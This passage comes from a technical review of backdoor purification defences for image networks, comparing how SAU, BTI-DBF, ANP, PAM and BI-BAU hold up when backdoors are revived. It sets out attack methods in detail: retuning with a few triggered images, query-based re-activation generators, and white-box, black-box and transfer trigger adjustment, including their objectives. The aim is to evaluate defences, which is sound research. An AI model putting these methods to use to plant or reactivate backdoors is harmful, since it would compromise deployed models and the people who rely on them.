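Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues, who developed BI-BAU, repeated the test on ten attacks and added SAU. They also used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with one to five triggered images for each attack. The table shows some of their ASRs, in percent, before and after retuning.

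| Attack | Exact purification | SAU | BTI-DBF | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.1 → 0.0 | 3.0 → 96.9 | 5.4 → 88.6 | 0.6 → 3.6 |
| Blended overlay | 0.0 → 0.0 | 8.0 → 45.2 | 82.6 → 96.5 | 4.3 → 27.5 |
| WaNet | 0.3 → 0.1 | 1.8 → 96.1 | 8.0 → 97.7 | 0.6 → 6.9 |
| Input-Aware | 1.0 → 0.8 | 6.8 → 68.5 | 3.8 → 29.1 | 4.2 → 51.6 |
| SSBA | 0.0 → 26.1 | 2.7 → 73.5 | 1.8 → 2.3 | 0.7 → 44.9 |
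| Refool | 2.6 → 70.8 | 3.1 → 88.5 | 20.6 → 88.7 | 0.7 → 75.0 |
| Average of all ten | 0.4 → 10.0 | 10.8 → 77.7 | 25.5 → 68.3 | 17.1 → 51.4 |

SAU had the lowest average ASR of these three practical defences before retuning and the highest afterwards. Ordinary adversarial training was also vulnerable to retuning. In a separate test on four attacks, it reduced average ASR to 5.3%, but retuning raised this to 65.7%.

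The averages for BTI-DBF and ANP can be misleading because they include repairs that had failed before retuning. After BTI-DBF, for example, the blended overlay still had an ASR of 82.6%, so there was little of the backdoor for retuning to restore.

The Refool row shows why a control is necessary. Retuning raised ASR to 70.8% even after exact purification, so most of the rise to 88.5% for SAU may reflect how easily a network learns this trigger, regardless of its earlier training. SSBA had the same problem to a lesser degree. On SSBA, BTI-DBF resisted retuning much better than exact purification did, so exact purification isn't a strict upper limit on what a defence can achieve.

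The two studies disagree about ANP and the BadNets patch. ASR returned to 100% in Min and colleagues' test but only to 3.6% in the later one. The poisoning rate can't be the reason, because Min and colleagues got 100% with both 5% and 10% poisoned images. A more likely explanation is the amount of pruning. ANP lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points in their test and by almost four in the later one. Heavier pruning may have removed more of what the backdoor needed to return.

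The exact procedure in the later test is also somewhat unclear. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues write that they added clean images equal to 0.02% of the training set, which would be only ten images. If that figure is correct and not a typo for 2%, triggered images made up a much larger share of the retuning set than in the original test, and the results would overstate how easily the backdoors return.

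*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar revival in LLaVA, a model that combines images and text. After fine-pruning or CLP, as few as 50 poisoned examples brought back a high ASR. The test included a backdoored model without any defence but no clean model, so it can't separate revival from new learning. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) includes a clean model as a control in its test on a language model and also finds a fast revival.

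### Turning the retuned model into an attack on inputs

An attacker who can't change the purified model can still change the images they send to it. In their query-based re-activation attack, Min and colleagues start with a retuned copy of the purified model, in which the backdoor works again, and search for a change to the image that has the same effect as the change to the weights.

A small generator network φ produces a separate change for each image x, of at most ε = 16/255 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the generator means choosing its weights to minimise the average of

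D(retuned(x), purified(x + εφ(x))) + α · loss(exact(x + εφ(x)), y)

D measures the difference between two models' outputs. The first term is small when the purified model's output on the altered image is similar to the retuned model's output on the original. The generator is trained on 500 clean and 500 triggered images, so it has to restore the attacker's label on triggered images without changing the outputs on clean ones.

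In the second term, "exact" is a model repaired by exact purification, used in place of a clean model, and y is the correct label. This term penalises changes that also make that model misclassify. Min and colleagues added it because the first term alone produced changes that, like ordinary adversarial examples, also worked on clean models.

The full attack raised the attack success rate of purified CIFAR-10 models by an average of 66 percentage points across five defences and four kinds of backdoor. When Min and colleagues applied the same kind of change to clean images, the purified models rarely chose the target class. Clean models also rarely chose it when given altered images that contained the trigger. The attack's success therefore depended on both the old trigger and a model that had once had the backdoor.

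This is good evidence that a remnant of the backdoor survives, although part of the selectivity comes from the training objective, which rewards it. The attack also depends on retuning having restored the backdoor. Where it had not, the generator had nothing to imitate, and Min and colleagues left those defences out of their additional query tests.

The name "query-based" describes the use of the finished generator, when the attacker only sends images to the model and reads the answers, better than it describes the generator's training. Training requires a retuned copy of the purified model, and therefore access to its weights. It also requires an exactly purified model. Ordinary gradient descent would also need gradients through the purified model, which queries alone don't provide.

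A more realistic attacker could repair and retune their own copy of the backdoored model, then train a generator on the result, but they would have to guess which defence the victim used. When Min and colleagues trained the generator using one defence and attacked models repaired with others, the average ASR was 32.1%. This is much lower than when the defences matched, but still serious if the victim believes the backdoor is gone.

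When Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the query-based attack raised average ASR from 10.8% to 45.7% for SAU, from 25.5% to 56.2% for BTI-DBF and from 17.1% to 45.0% for ANP. These gains of 28 to 35 points are about half as large as in the original experiment, partly because some defences had left more of the backdoor working. Exact purification again kept ASR low, at 1.5% on average. Even Refool, which retuning had revived, reached only 4.3% against this defence.

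### Adjusting the old trigger

Mingli Zhu and colleagues, whose 2024 study reported dormant backdoors in models with an ASR close to zero, took a more direct approach. They kept the purified model fixed and searched for one small change Δ to add to every triggered image:

minimise over |Δ| ≤ 0.05: Σ [loss(f(x′ + Δ), t) − λ · log(1 − q)]

Here x′ is an image with the old trigger, t is the target class, and q is the model's probability for the most likely class other than t. Lowering the first term makes the target class more likely, and lowering the second makes that other class less likely. The limit of 0.05 applies to each pixel value. This is similar to I-BAU's search for a shared perturbation, except that it starts from triggered images and targets a particular class.

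They tried three versions, which differ in what the attacker can see:

- The white-box attacker knows the purified model's weights and follows the gradient.
- The black-box attacker sees only the probabilities that the model returns. The search changes random squares of Δ and keeps a change if the loss falls.
- The transfer attacker never uses the victim's model during the search. They repair their own copies of the backdoored model with three other defences and look for a Δ that works on all three.

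The table gives average ASR in percent over seven attacks, for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned.

| Defence | After repair | White-box | Black-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 6.8 | 84.8 | 60.3 | 85.2 |
| SAU | 2.1 | 91.5 | 43.2 | 80.6 |
| FST | 2.4 | 96.5 | 55.3 | 70.3 |
| FT-SAM | 4.4 | 96.0 | 75.1 | – |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 29.0 | 97.2 | 54.0 | 99.5 |
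| Neural Cleanse | 57.2 | 97.6 | 71.6 | 99.2 |

The published transfer results for FT-SAM are identical to the white-box results for I-BAU for every attack. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the table omits the FT-SAM transfer results.

On average over the six defences, the white-box attack raised ASR by 77 points and the black-box attack by 43. The transfer results are the most worrying in practice, because this attacker doesn't have to query the victim's model before using the trigger. The attacker does need a copy of the backdoored model, but would have one if they supplied it. The transfer attack also used a smaller Δ, with a total length of at most 1, while a limit of 0.05 on each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values allows a length of up to 2.8.

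The black-box attacker needs a lot of access by comparison. The search used 1,000 triggered images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image, so it could involve up to ten million queries, which the operator of an online service might notice. However, in a test with the blended attack, using fewer images made little difference to ASR.

Adding random noise to every query didn't solve the problem. On a model with a blended backdoor that had been repaired with SAU, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel lowered the black-box ASR from 73% to 57%, but it also reduced clean accuracy to 68%, which harmed users more than the attacker.

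Mingli Zhu and colleagues also attacked repaired versions of CLIP. After repair with CleanCLIP, a defence designed for this type of model, the white-box attack raised the average attack success rate from 26.8% to 80.5%, and the transfer attack raised it to 70.2%.

### Would the same attack work on a clean network?

Networks without a backdoor are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, so a search that pushes images into the target class might succeed on a purified model even if no backdoor remains. To check this, Mingli Zhu and colleagues also ran their attack on clean models. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

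| Network and dataset | White-box, clean model | White-box, purified models | Black-box, clean model | Black-box, purified models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 | 14.0 | 40.8 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.3 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 51.0 |

For the main CIFAR-10 setting, the objection is largely right. The white-box attack reached 85.0% on a network with no backdoor, so a surviving backdoor could explain a difference of only 8.9 points. In the black-box case, the difference is 3 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the white-box difference is 31 points, so almost half of the attack's success can't be explained by the ordinary weakness of clean networks.

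Even these differences may be too large, because the averages for purified models include failed repairs. Neural Cleanse left four of the seven CIFAR-10 backdoors with an ASR of 97% or more. For the four defences that had reduced average ASR below 7%, the mean is 92.2% with the white-box attack (7.2 points above the clean model) and 58.5% with the black-box attack (1.5 points above). Failed repairs may account for more of the gap on Tiny ImageNet, where I-BAU did badly in Wei and colleagues' tests.

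I-BAU's rise from 6.8% to 84.8% brings it almost exactly to the clean model's level. SAU's white-box figure of 91.5% is above the clean model's, but its black-box figure of 43.2% is well below the clean model's, so on average a SAU model was harder to attack with queries than a network that had never had a backdoor.

One reason not to dismiss the CIFAR-10 result entirely is that the attack already succeeds 85% of the time on clean models, which leaves little room for improvement. The share of images that resisted it fell from 15% on the clean model to 6% on purified ones, which is a large relative change. A tighter limit on Δ might separate the models better, as might a test that adds the same Δ to images without the old trigger. If Δ works just as well on those images, it is an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

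The transfer attack has no clean-model control. The attacker practises on copies that come from the same backdoored network as the victim's model, so these copies share many of its natural weaknesses as well as any remnant of the backdoor. An 80.6% ASR against SAU shows that the attack is dangerous, but not whether it exploits the natural weaknesses, the remnant or both. The retuning test avoids this problem because it includes clean models, which reached an average ASR of 2.7% in Min and colleagues' main test, compared with 84% to 98% for models treated with the five practical defences.

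A test of newer defences has a similar gap. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) introduced a pruning method that learns a mask together with its inverse. The mask should remove the backdoor and keep ordinary accuracy, while the inverse should do the opposite. This helps the method distinguish the neurons behind the backdoor from those behind ordinary accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues applied the black-box re-activation attack to GTSRB models with five kinds of backdoor and two network types.

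The attack success rate (ASR) averaged about 60% for the invertible masks, 61% for FT-SAM and 40% for SAU. Dunnett and colleagues ran no clean models in this comparison. In Mingli Zhu and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, the clean model reached 50.9%, so SAU's 40% may not indicate a surviving backdoor. The two studies used partly different networks, so this comparison is rough. Results varied widely between backdoors. For SSBA, ASR returned to at least 94% with the invertible masks but was about 70% with SAU. For BadNets on a ResNet, SAU held ASR to 0.4%.

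After any of the three defences, models classified the altered images correctly only about a third as often as the original models had classified clean images correctly. SAU's ASR was lower because its models more often chose a wrong class other than the attacker's. This may be another effect of SAU's unlearning loss.

### Looking for the backdoor inside the network

A measure of the network's internal activity could in principle find a dormant backdoor without an attack. Mingli Zhu and colleagues proposed the backdoor existence coefficient for this purpose. They first find the neurons in each layer of the backdoored model that respond most to the trigger. They then run the same triggered images through the purified model and through a clean one, and score how closely the activity in the corresponding positions resembles that of the backdoored model. A score of 1 means the same pattern of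 activity. The coefficient is an average over the N layers:

coefficient = (1/N) Σ (S_purified − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

S_purified and S_clean are the similarity scores of the purified and clean models in a layer. The backdoored model has a coefficient of 1 and the clean model has 0. If the purified model scores 0.8 in some layer and the clean model 0.5, that layer contributes 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

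The coefficient stayed well above zero in many models whose ASR was close to zero. It was relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU and notably high for FST. For most attacks, defences with a higher coefficient also had a higher ASR under the white-box attack, which suggests the coefficient measures something relevant.

However, a purified model starts as a copy of the backdoored one, so its neurons keep their positions and may behave similarly for reasons unrelated to the trigger. A clean model trained from a different random start has unrelated neurons in those positions. This difference alone would lower S_clean and raise the coefficient of every purified model. A fairer baseline would be a clean model that shares more of the backdoored model's training history.

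Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues also measured the coefficient, using the last ten convolutional layers of ResNet-18 and a rescaled version of the formula. Converted back to the original scale, their results for the BadNets patch seem inconsistent with their retuning results.

| Defence | Coefficient | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.62 | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| SAU | 0.11 | 3.0% | 96.9% |
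| BTI-DBF | 0.09 | 5.4% | 88.6% |

The model with by far the highest coefficient was the only one in which the backdoor did not return. The coefficients and ASR figures may come from separate repairs, but that seems unlikely to reverse the order. One possible reason is that pruning can cut the backdoor's route to the target class while leaving most of the surrounding activity unchanged. SAU and BTI-DBF adjust the whole network, which can change its activity without making the backdoor harder to relearn. A low coefficient is therefore weak evidence of removal, and a defender couldn't calculate it anyway, since it requires both the trigger and a clean model.

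## Can a backdoor be removed so that it does not return?

Any network, even one that has never had a backdoor, can learn one from enough triggered examples. No repair can prevent this, so a realistic goal is a purified model that learns the attacker's trigger no faster than a clean model would. In most retuning tests, exact purification came close to this goal, but the practical defences did not. Min and colleagues looked for the difference in weight space, and their findings led them to a new defence.

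### Moving back towards the backdoored model

Min and colleagues used parameter interpolation to diagnose purified models instead of repairing them. They drew a straight line from the backdoored weights W₀ to the purified weights W₁ and measured ASR at points along it:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

With ordinary defences, the attack success rate was already above 20% when the backdoored model supplied about half of the mixture. With exact purification, it stayed at 2% or below until the backdoored model supplied more than 80%. Clean accuracy hardly changed along the interpolation lines, so the models in between were working classifiers that differed mainly in how they responded to the trigger.

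Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary defences stop too early, when the attack success rate (ASR) is low but the model is still close to the backdoored one. Exact purification moves the model further away, which makes the backdoor harder to restore by retuning.

The measurements fit this explanation, but t is a fraction of the line from W₀ to the purified model, not a distance. Suppose the trigger stops working 2 units from W₀ in every direction. On the way back to W₀, a purified model that started 4 units away would regain the backdoor at t = 0.5, and one that started 10 units away would regain it at t = 0.2. But a model 4 units away would also regain it at t = 0.2 if it had moved in a direction in which the trigger fails after 0.8 units. The curves alone can't show whether exact purification moves the weights further or in a direction in which the trigger fails sooner.

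Research on removing knowledge from language models suggests that the direction in which unlearning moves the weights matters a great deal. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) took 30 models from which unlearning methods had removed some facts and retrained them on a mixture of those facts and other data. The distance that unlearning had moved the weights predicted relearning poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (−1 would be perfect). Random damage also moves the weights a long way, without removing anything selectively. A score for whether the changes fell on weights that mattered more for the removed facts than for everything else predicted relearning better, with a correlation of −0.78.

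Exact purification may also delay the backdoor's return as backdoored weights are mixed back in, for a reason that has little to do with removal. Training on the real trigger with correct labels could well teach a model to count the trigger as evidence against the target class, which a clean model has no reason to do. Suppose again that the trigger adds 6 to the target class's score and needs to add 2 to succeed, and that its effect changes in proportion to t. If the purified model ignored the trigger, a mixture with 80% backdoored weights would still add 4.8. To keep the backdoor inactive up to that point, the purified model would have to lower the target class's score by 14 when the trigger was present, since 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 14 = 2. Real networks don't behave this simply, because changes in many layers compound.

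Error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, rises along the line between the backdoored and purified models' parameters. Min and colleagues also conclude from this that the two models lie in separate low-loss regions, but that doesn't follow. The error is near zero for the backdoored model and near 100% for the purified one, so it has to rise somewhere between them. Separate regions would usually have a barrier between them, meaning a stretch where the loss is higher than at either end, and Min and colleagues found almost no barrier on clean images.

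### Path-Aware Minimization

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the defence that Min and colleagues built on this diagnosis, combines interpolation with reconstructed triggers. It starts from the backdoored weights and trains on the clean set together with images carrying triggers that BTI-DBF has reconstructed, all with correct labels. Each update has four steps:

1. Find the direction from the current weights W to the backdoored weights W₀.
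2. Take a step of length ρ in that direction, which gives a temporary model W̃ = W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at W̃ on a batch of training images.
4. Return to W and move it a short way against that gradient.

Suppose a model has two weights, with W₀ = (3, 4), W = (0, 0) and ρ = 0.5. The difference W₀ − W is (3, 4) and its length is 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Moving a distance ρ from W in that direction gives the temporary model, (0.3, 0.4). The program computes the gradient there, applies the update to W and discards the temporary model. If the gradient is (0.2, 0.1) and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weights are (−0.02, −0.01).

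The step back restores a training signal that ordinary tuning loses. Suppose the backdoor works whenever the model is within 2 units of W₀. Once the model is 2.1 units away, ordinary tuning produces little gradient to move it further. With ρ = 0.5, the temporary model would be only 1.6 units away and would still respond to the trigger, so its gradient would keep moving W away from W₀ until W was at least 2.5 units away. PAM therefore adds a safety margin of about ρ. Lubana and colleagues had earlier proposed a related method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, and used it on synthetic datasets to make models rely less on misleading cues.

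Because ρ is a distance rather than a fraction, its effect depends on how far the model has already moved. In the example, the step covers a tenth of the way back. If W were only 0.2 units from W₀, the same step would overshoot the backdoored model by 0.3. At the start, W equals W₀, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no direction. The published algorithm doesn't cover this case. A program could take one ordinary training step first, or add a tiny number to the denominator so that the first step back has length zero.

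The algorithm also treats the step as fixed when it computes the gradient, although the step's direction changes slightly whenever W changes. In the example, the exact gradient would have the same component along the line, but its component at right angles to the line would be a tenth smaller. This difference matters more early in training than it does once W is much farther than ρ from W₀, when it has little effect.

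### How PAM did under retuning

The table gives percentages averaged over four attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on the other datasets. The last column shows the effect of the same retuning on a model that never had a backdoor.

| Dataset, network and share of poisoned images | Accuracy before → after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retuning | Clean model after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 5% | 94.6 → 92.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
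| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% | 92.0 → 92.3 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 5% | 94.1 → 92.4 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161, 5% | 89.6 → 87.8 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 5% | 78.8 → 75.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18, 5% | 73.1 → 68.2 | 1.6 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

These are by far the best results of any practical defence in Min and colleagues' tests. In the first setting, retuning raised the other defences' average ASR to between 84% and 98%. On CIFAR-100, a model defended with PAM was about as hard to retune as a clean one.

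The paper's summary is more favourable than its results. It reports an average ASR below 4.5% after retuning across all three datasets, but the average was 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet and 4.55% in the main CIFAR-10 setting. Only the mean of the three datasets, about 4.3%, fits the claim. The summary also reports a loss of around 2% in clean accuracy, but Tiny ImageNet models lost almost five points. On that dataset, ASR for SSBA returned to 14.3%, compared with 2.7% for a clean model. Even so, the average ASR there was far below the 61% for BTI-DBF alone.

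The clearest evidence that the step back is responsible comes from Min and colleagues, who varied its length for the blended overlay on CIFAR-10. BTI-DBF alone, which uses reconstructed triggers but takes no step back, is a rough baseline.

| Length of the step back (ρ) | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF alone | 92.5% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
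| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Longer steps made models more resistant to the backdoor's return but reduced accuracy by a total of about two points. BTI-DBF had an attack success rate of zero before retuning, but the highest rate of any defence afterwards.

Min and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the weights would work as well as moving them towards W₀. They combined BTI-DBF's triggers with sharpness-aware minimisation (the technique behind FT-SAM), which moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss most. Retuning then raised the average ASR from 15% to 97%. This supports moving towards W₀, but the combination's settings may have been poorly chosen. Before retuning, it left the blended overlay with an ASR of 42.5%, although BTI-DBF alone had reduced it to zero.

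A defender would still have to choose ρ without knowing which attack they face. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for the blended overlay and SSBA but 0.9 for BadNets and the clean-label attack. They suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%. The largest value in the table above that meets this condition is 0.7, which worked as well as the 0.5 they used. The rule therefore seems workable, but the threshold has to suit the model. The DenseNet models had only about 90% accuracy before the repair, so probably no value of ρ would meet a 92% threshold.

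### Unlearning as deliberate forgetting

Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues object that PAM is limited by the quality of the triggers that BTI-DBF reconstructs. Their method, BI-BAU (blind inversion-backdoor adversarial unlearning), instead searches for adversarial examples throughout training. They presented it at the security conference CCS in November 2026.

Zhu and colleagues draw their theory from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Such networks suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on an old one. Researchers normally try to prevent this, but Zhu and colleagues try to cause it for the backdoor alone. They treat the model's history as three tasks in sequence: classifying clean images, responding to the trigger, and unlearning that response.

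They define unlearning as complete if the purified model gives the same outputs as a clean model on both clean and triggered images. This is stricter than a low ASR, which only requires the model to avoid the target class. To work out how to achieve it, they use an approximation in which the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, ∇f(x), stays fixed as the weights move. Let b be the change that backdoor training made to the weights, and u the change that unlearning makes. Complete unlearning then requires

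∇f(x) · (b + u) = 0

for every clean and every triggered image x.

If the backdoor is orthogonal to the clean task, ∇f(x) · b is zero for clean images, so u must not change their outputs either. For triggered images, the obvious solution is u = −b, which exactly reverses the backdoor training. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the unlearning task should be parallel to the backdoor task but in the opposite direction, and orthogonal to the clean task.

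This condition is only sufficient, though they call it necessary. For example, a model might have three weights, where clean images use the first, triggered images use the first two, and no image uses the third. If b = (0, 2, 0), then u = (0, −2, 0) and u = (0, −2, 5) both remove the backdoor, but the second isn't parallel to b. A large network has many such alternatives.

The theory also relies heavily on the approximation that gradients stay fixed. If they did, two models with identical outputs would relearn the backdoor at the same rate, and complete unlearning would guarantee resistance to retuning. In practice, two networks can give the same outputs while one still has filters that detect the trigger. Another assumption is that the order of the clean and backdoor tasks doesn't matter. Zhu and colleagues got similar results when they trained on the two tasks in either order, but they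 tested only the BadNets patch. Attacks that mix the two tasks, such as SIG and Narcissus, are the most likely to violate this assumption.

### Searching without a clean model

The theory implies that a useful adversarial example should behave like a real triggered image, in that the backdoored model should put it in the target class while a clean model should classify it correctly. The defender has the backdoored model but no clean one.

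Zhu and colleagues use expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure for problems in which both the data and the model are partly unknown. It alternates between estimating the hidden data from the current model and improving the model with those estimates. Here the hidden data are images that behave like triggered ones, and the model under repair replaces the missing clean model. In practice, each round searches for adversarial examples and then updates the weights, much as in SAU.

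The search takes 20 steps and may change each pixel by up to 25/255, or about 0.1, half of SAU's limit. It looks for an altered image x̃ that does three things:

- It makes the frozen backdoored model choose the target class.
- It keeps the current model's answer close to the correct label and to the backdoored model's answer on the original image.
- It shifts the features in the last hidden layer in the direction that separates the backdoored model's final weights from the current ones.

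The setting k controls how far this shift may interfere with the image's ordinary features. At k = 1, the preferred shift is at right angles to them. At k = 0, it points directly against them, which attacks the backdoor harder but damages the features that make the image recognisable.

In the first round, the current and backdoored models are identical, so the search requires the same network to predict both the target class and the correct one. The difference in their final weights is also zero, much as PAM has no direction at its first step. The comparison can become more useful to the search only after the models begin to differ.

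The update then trains the current model on clean images and on the altered ones, all with correct labels, while adding two penalties:

γ₁ / (1 + d_u) + γ₂ · d_c

Both d_u and d_c measure squared distance from the backdoored weights, but d_u emphasises weights that affect the model's answers on the adversarial examples, while d_c emphasises those that affect its answers on clean images. With γ₁ = 1, the first penalty is 1 at the backdoored weights and falls to 0.2 when d_u reaches 4, so moving away lowers it. The second penalty grows with movement that could harm clean accuracy. Like PAM, BI-BAU therefore moves the model away from its backdoored starting point, but it also controls which weights move. Chen and colleagues found that something close to this matters in language models.

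The targeted version of BI-BAU requires the defender to know the target class. The untargeted version does not, because the first aim of its search is to make the backdoored model give any wrong answer.

### How BI-BAU did

Zhu and colleagues repaired models containing ten kinds of backdoor, then applied Min and colleagues' retuning test and query-based re-activation attack. The table gives average percentages for ResNet-18.

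| Dataset and defence | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning | ASR under query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 90.3 | 97.0 | – | – |
| Exact purification | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| PAM | 83.1 | 12.9 | 45.2 | 30.7 |
| BI-BAU, targeted | 83.6 | 4.0 | 16.7 | 6.5 |
| BI-BAU, untargeted | 84.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 5.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, no defence | 47.8 | 98.6 | – | – |
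| Exact purification | 38.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| PAM | 36.6 | 14.8 | 64.6 | 37.5 |
| BI-BAU, targeted | 33.7 | 5.3 | 13.5 | 4.7 |
| BI-BAU, untargeted | 36.3 | 4.4 | 31.9 | 7.4 |

On CIFAR-10, untargeted BI-BAU came close to exact purification without access to the real trigger. It did better on Refool, where retuning raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 11.6%, compared with 70.8% after exact purification. One result in the targeted row is doubtful because the paper prints the same accuracy and ASR after repair for SIG and Narcissus.

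The untargeted version was much less reliable on Tiny ImageNet, where retuning brought SIG back to 96.7% and Narcissus to 66.7%. The version's average of 31.9% was only slightly better than the 37.9% of RNP, an older pruning method that kept more accuracy. The targeted version held Narcissus to 1.2%, but SIG still returned to 65.9%.

In the paper's standard test of eight attacks on Tiny ImageNet, BTI-DBF had a slightly lower average attack success rate (ASR) than untargeted BI-BAU (1.4% against 1.9%) and higher accuracy (41.2% against 39.8%). In the wider test of ten attacks, retuning raised BTI-DBF's ASR from 2.4% to 76.0%.

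An ablation on four CIFAR-10 attacks helps explain BI-BAU's resistance. Zhu and colleagues added two groups of terms to ordinary adversarial training. One group protects clean accuracy, and the other consists of the feature shift in the search and the reward for moving away from the backdoored weights.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.1% | 5.3% | 65.7% |
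| With the accuracy terms | 87.1% | 10.2% | 74.6% |
| With the backdoor terms | 80.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| With both (BI-BAU) | 84.2% | 1.6% | 5.5% |

The backdoor terms account for nearly all the resistance, and the accuracy terms recover about three points of the accuracy lost to the backdoor terms. The test doesn't show which of the two backdoor terms matters more. The backdoor existence coefficient doesn't help answer this either, because on the original scale BI-BAU scored about 0.07 for the BadNets patch, close to BTI-DBF and SAU, which didn't withstand retuning.

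Zhu and colleagues also repaired a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, taken from CLIP and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Retuning raised average ASR from 2.9% to 18.5% for the targeted version and from 5.4% to 19.3% for the untargeted one, but the ASR of the BadNets patch rose to 55% in the untargeted version. Removing the blended overlay reduced accuracy from 95% to 73%. In a separate test on CLIP itself, BI-BAU kept ASR low before and after retuning. With CleanCLIP, BadNets returned to an ASR of 42.7%, and BadCLIP, an attack designed for such models, remained at 92.1%.

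### Is the comparison with PAM fair?

PAM did far worse in Zhu and colleagues' tests than in those of Min and colleagues, who developed it. Min and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 images with a BadNets patch, and retuning a PAM model left ASR at 1.5%. Zhu and colleagues measured 58.1% with the same poisoning rate and the same number of triggered images. The two results are hard to reconcile because Zhu and colleagues give detailed settings for BI-BAU but no value of ρ for PAM, and their retuning set may have contained only ten clean images.

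The paper's explanation, that PAM fails when BTI-DBF can't reconstruct the trigger, fits some of the evidence. Retuning a PAM model raised the attack success rate to 69.6% for SIG and 72.7% for Narcissus, compared with 0% and 2.6% after exact purification, which uses the real trigger. But PAM had reduced Narcissus to zero before retuning, so the reconstructed triggers were good enough to suppress the backdoor until then. BadNets doesn't fit the explanation at all, because its trigger is one of the easiest to reconstruct. Refool returned to 82.5%, but it also came back after exact purification, so poor reconstruction can't fully explain its return.

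PAM did better than targeted BI-BAU on GTSRB with a VGG19 network, except after retuning. It reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to zero and withstood the query-based attack completely, while BI-BAU had an ASR of 7.8% after repair and 9.0% under that attack. After retuning, BI-BAU's ASR was 11.3% and PAM's was 31.9%.

Like PAM, BI-BAU needs different settings for different attacks. Zhu and colleagues used k = 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool, and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and the two adaptive attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. For these five, they also used a learning rate five times higher and cut the weight of the penalty that protects clean accuracy by a factor of 100. The untargeted version doesn't need the target class, but choosing these settings still requires knowing the kind of attack. A defender who chose k by clean accuracy alone would tend to pick a high value, and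 Zhu and colleagues found that higher values generally left more of the backdoor. BI-BAU has no equivalent of PAM's rule for choosing ρ.

The main comparison also has no figures for a clean model. Zhu and colleagues write that clean models resisted the same attacks, but without those figures it is hard to tell how much of a returning ASR comes from new learning.

### Stronger retuning and adaptive poisoning

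Both defences were tested against retuning with fixed settings. Min and colleagues used one learning rate per dataset, but an attacker who can fine-tune a model could try several. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several unlearning methods on a language model that had been made to forget dangerous biology, and found that none could prevent relearning once the attacker tried enough learning rates. That attacker had about a thousand relevant training questions, far more than the few triggered images in the backdoor tests. A comparable test for backdoors would vary the learning rate and the number of triggered images, and retune a clean model in the same way each time.

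An attacker can also strengthen a backdoor before the repair. BI-BAU had lost almost 18 points of accuracy against the strengthened versions of Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, but retuning did little to revive these backdoors. ASR rose only from 2.3% to 6.6% for Adap-Blend and fell from 9.6% to 8.8% for Adap-Patch.

An attacker who trains a backdoor to evade a known defence may stop the backdoor from working. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* describes OrthoPurify, which analyses each weight matrix separately and removes the directions it identifies with the backdoor. The paper tests it against an attacker who knew the method and added a penalty during training to hide the backdoor from it. With the penalty's weight at 0.27 or less, the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time before the repair, but OrthoPurify removed it completely. At 0.28 or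 more, the backdoor worked at most 5.5% of the time even without a defence. However, the defender had also lowered the method's detection angle from its default of 50 degrees to 20, and a real defender wouldn't know that this was necessary.

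## Do these defences work on language models?

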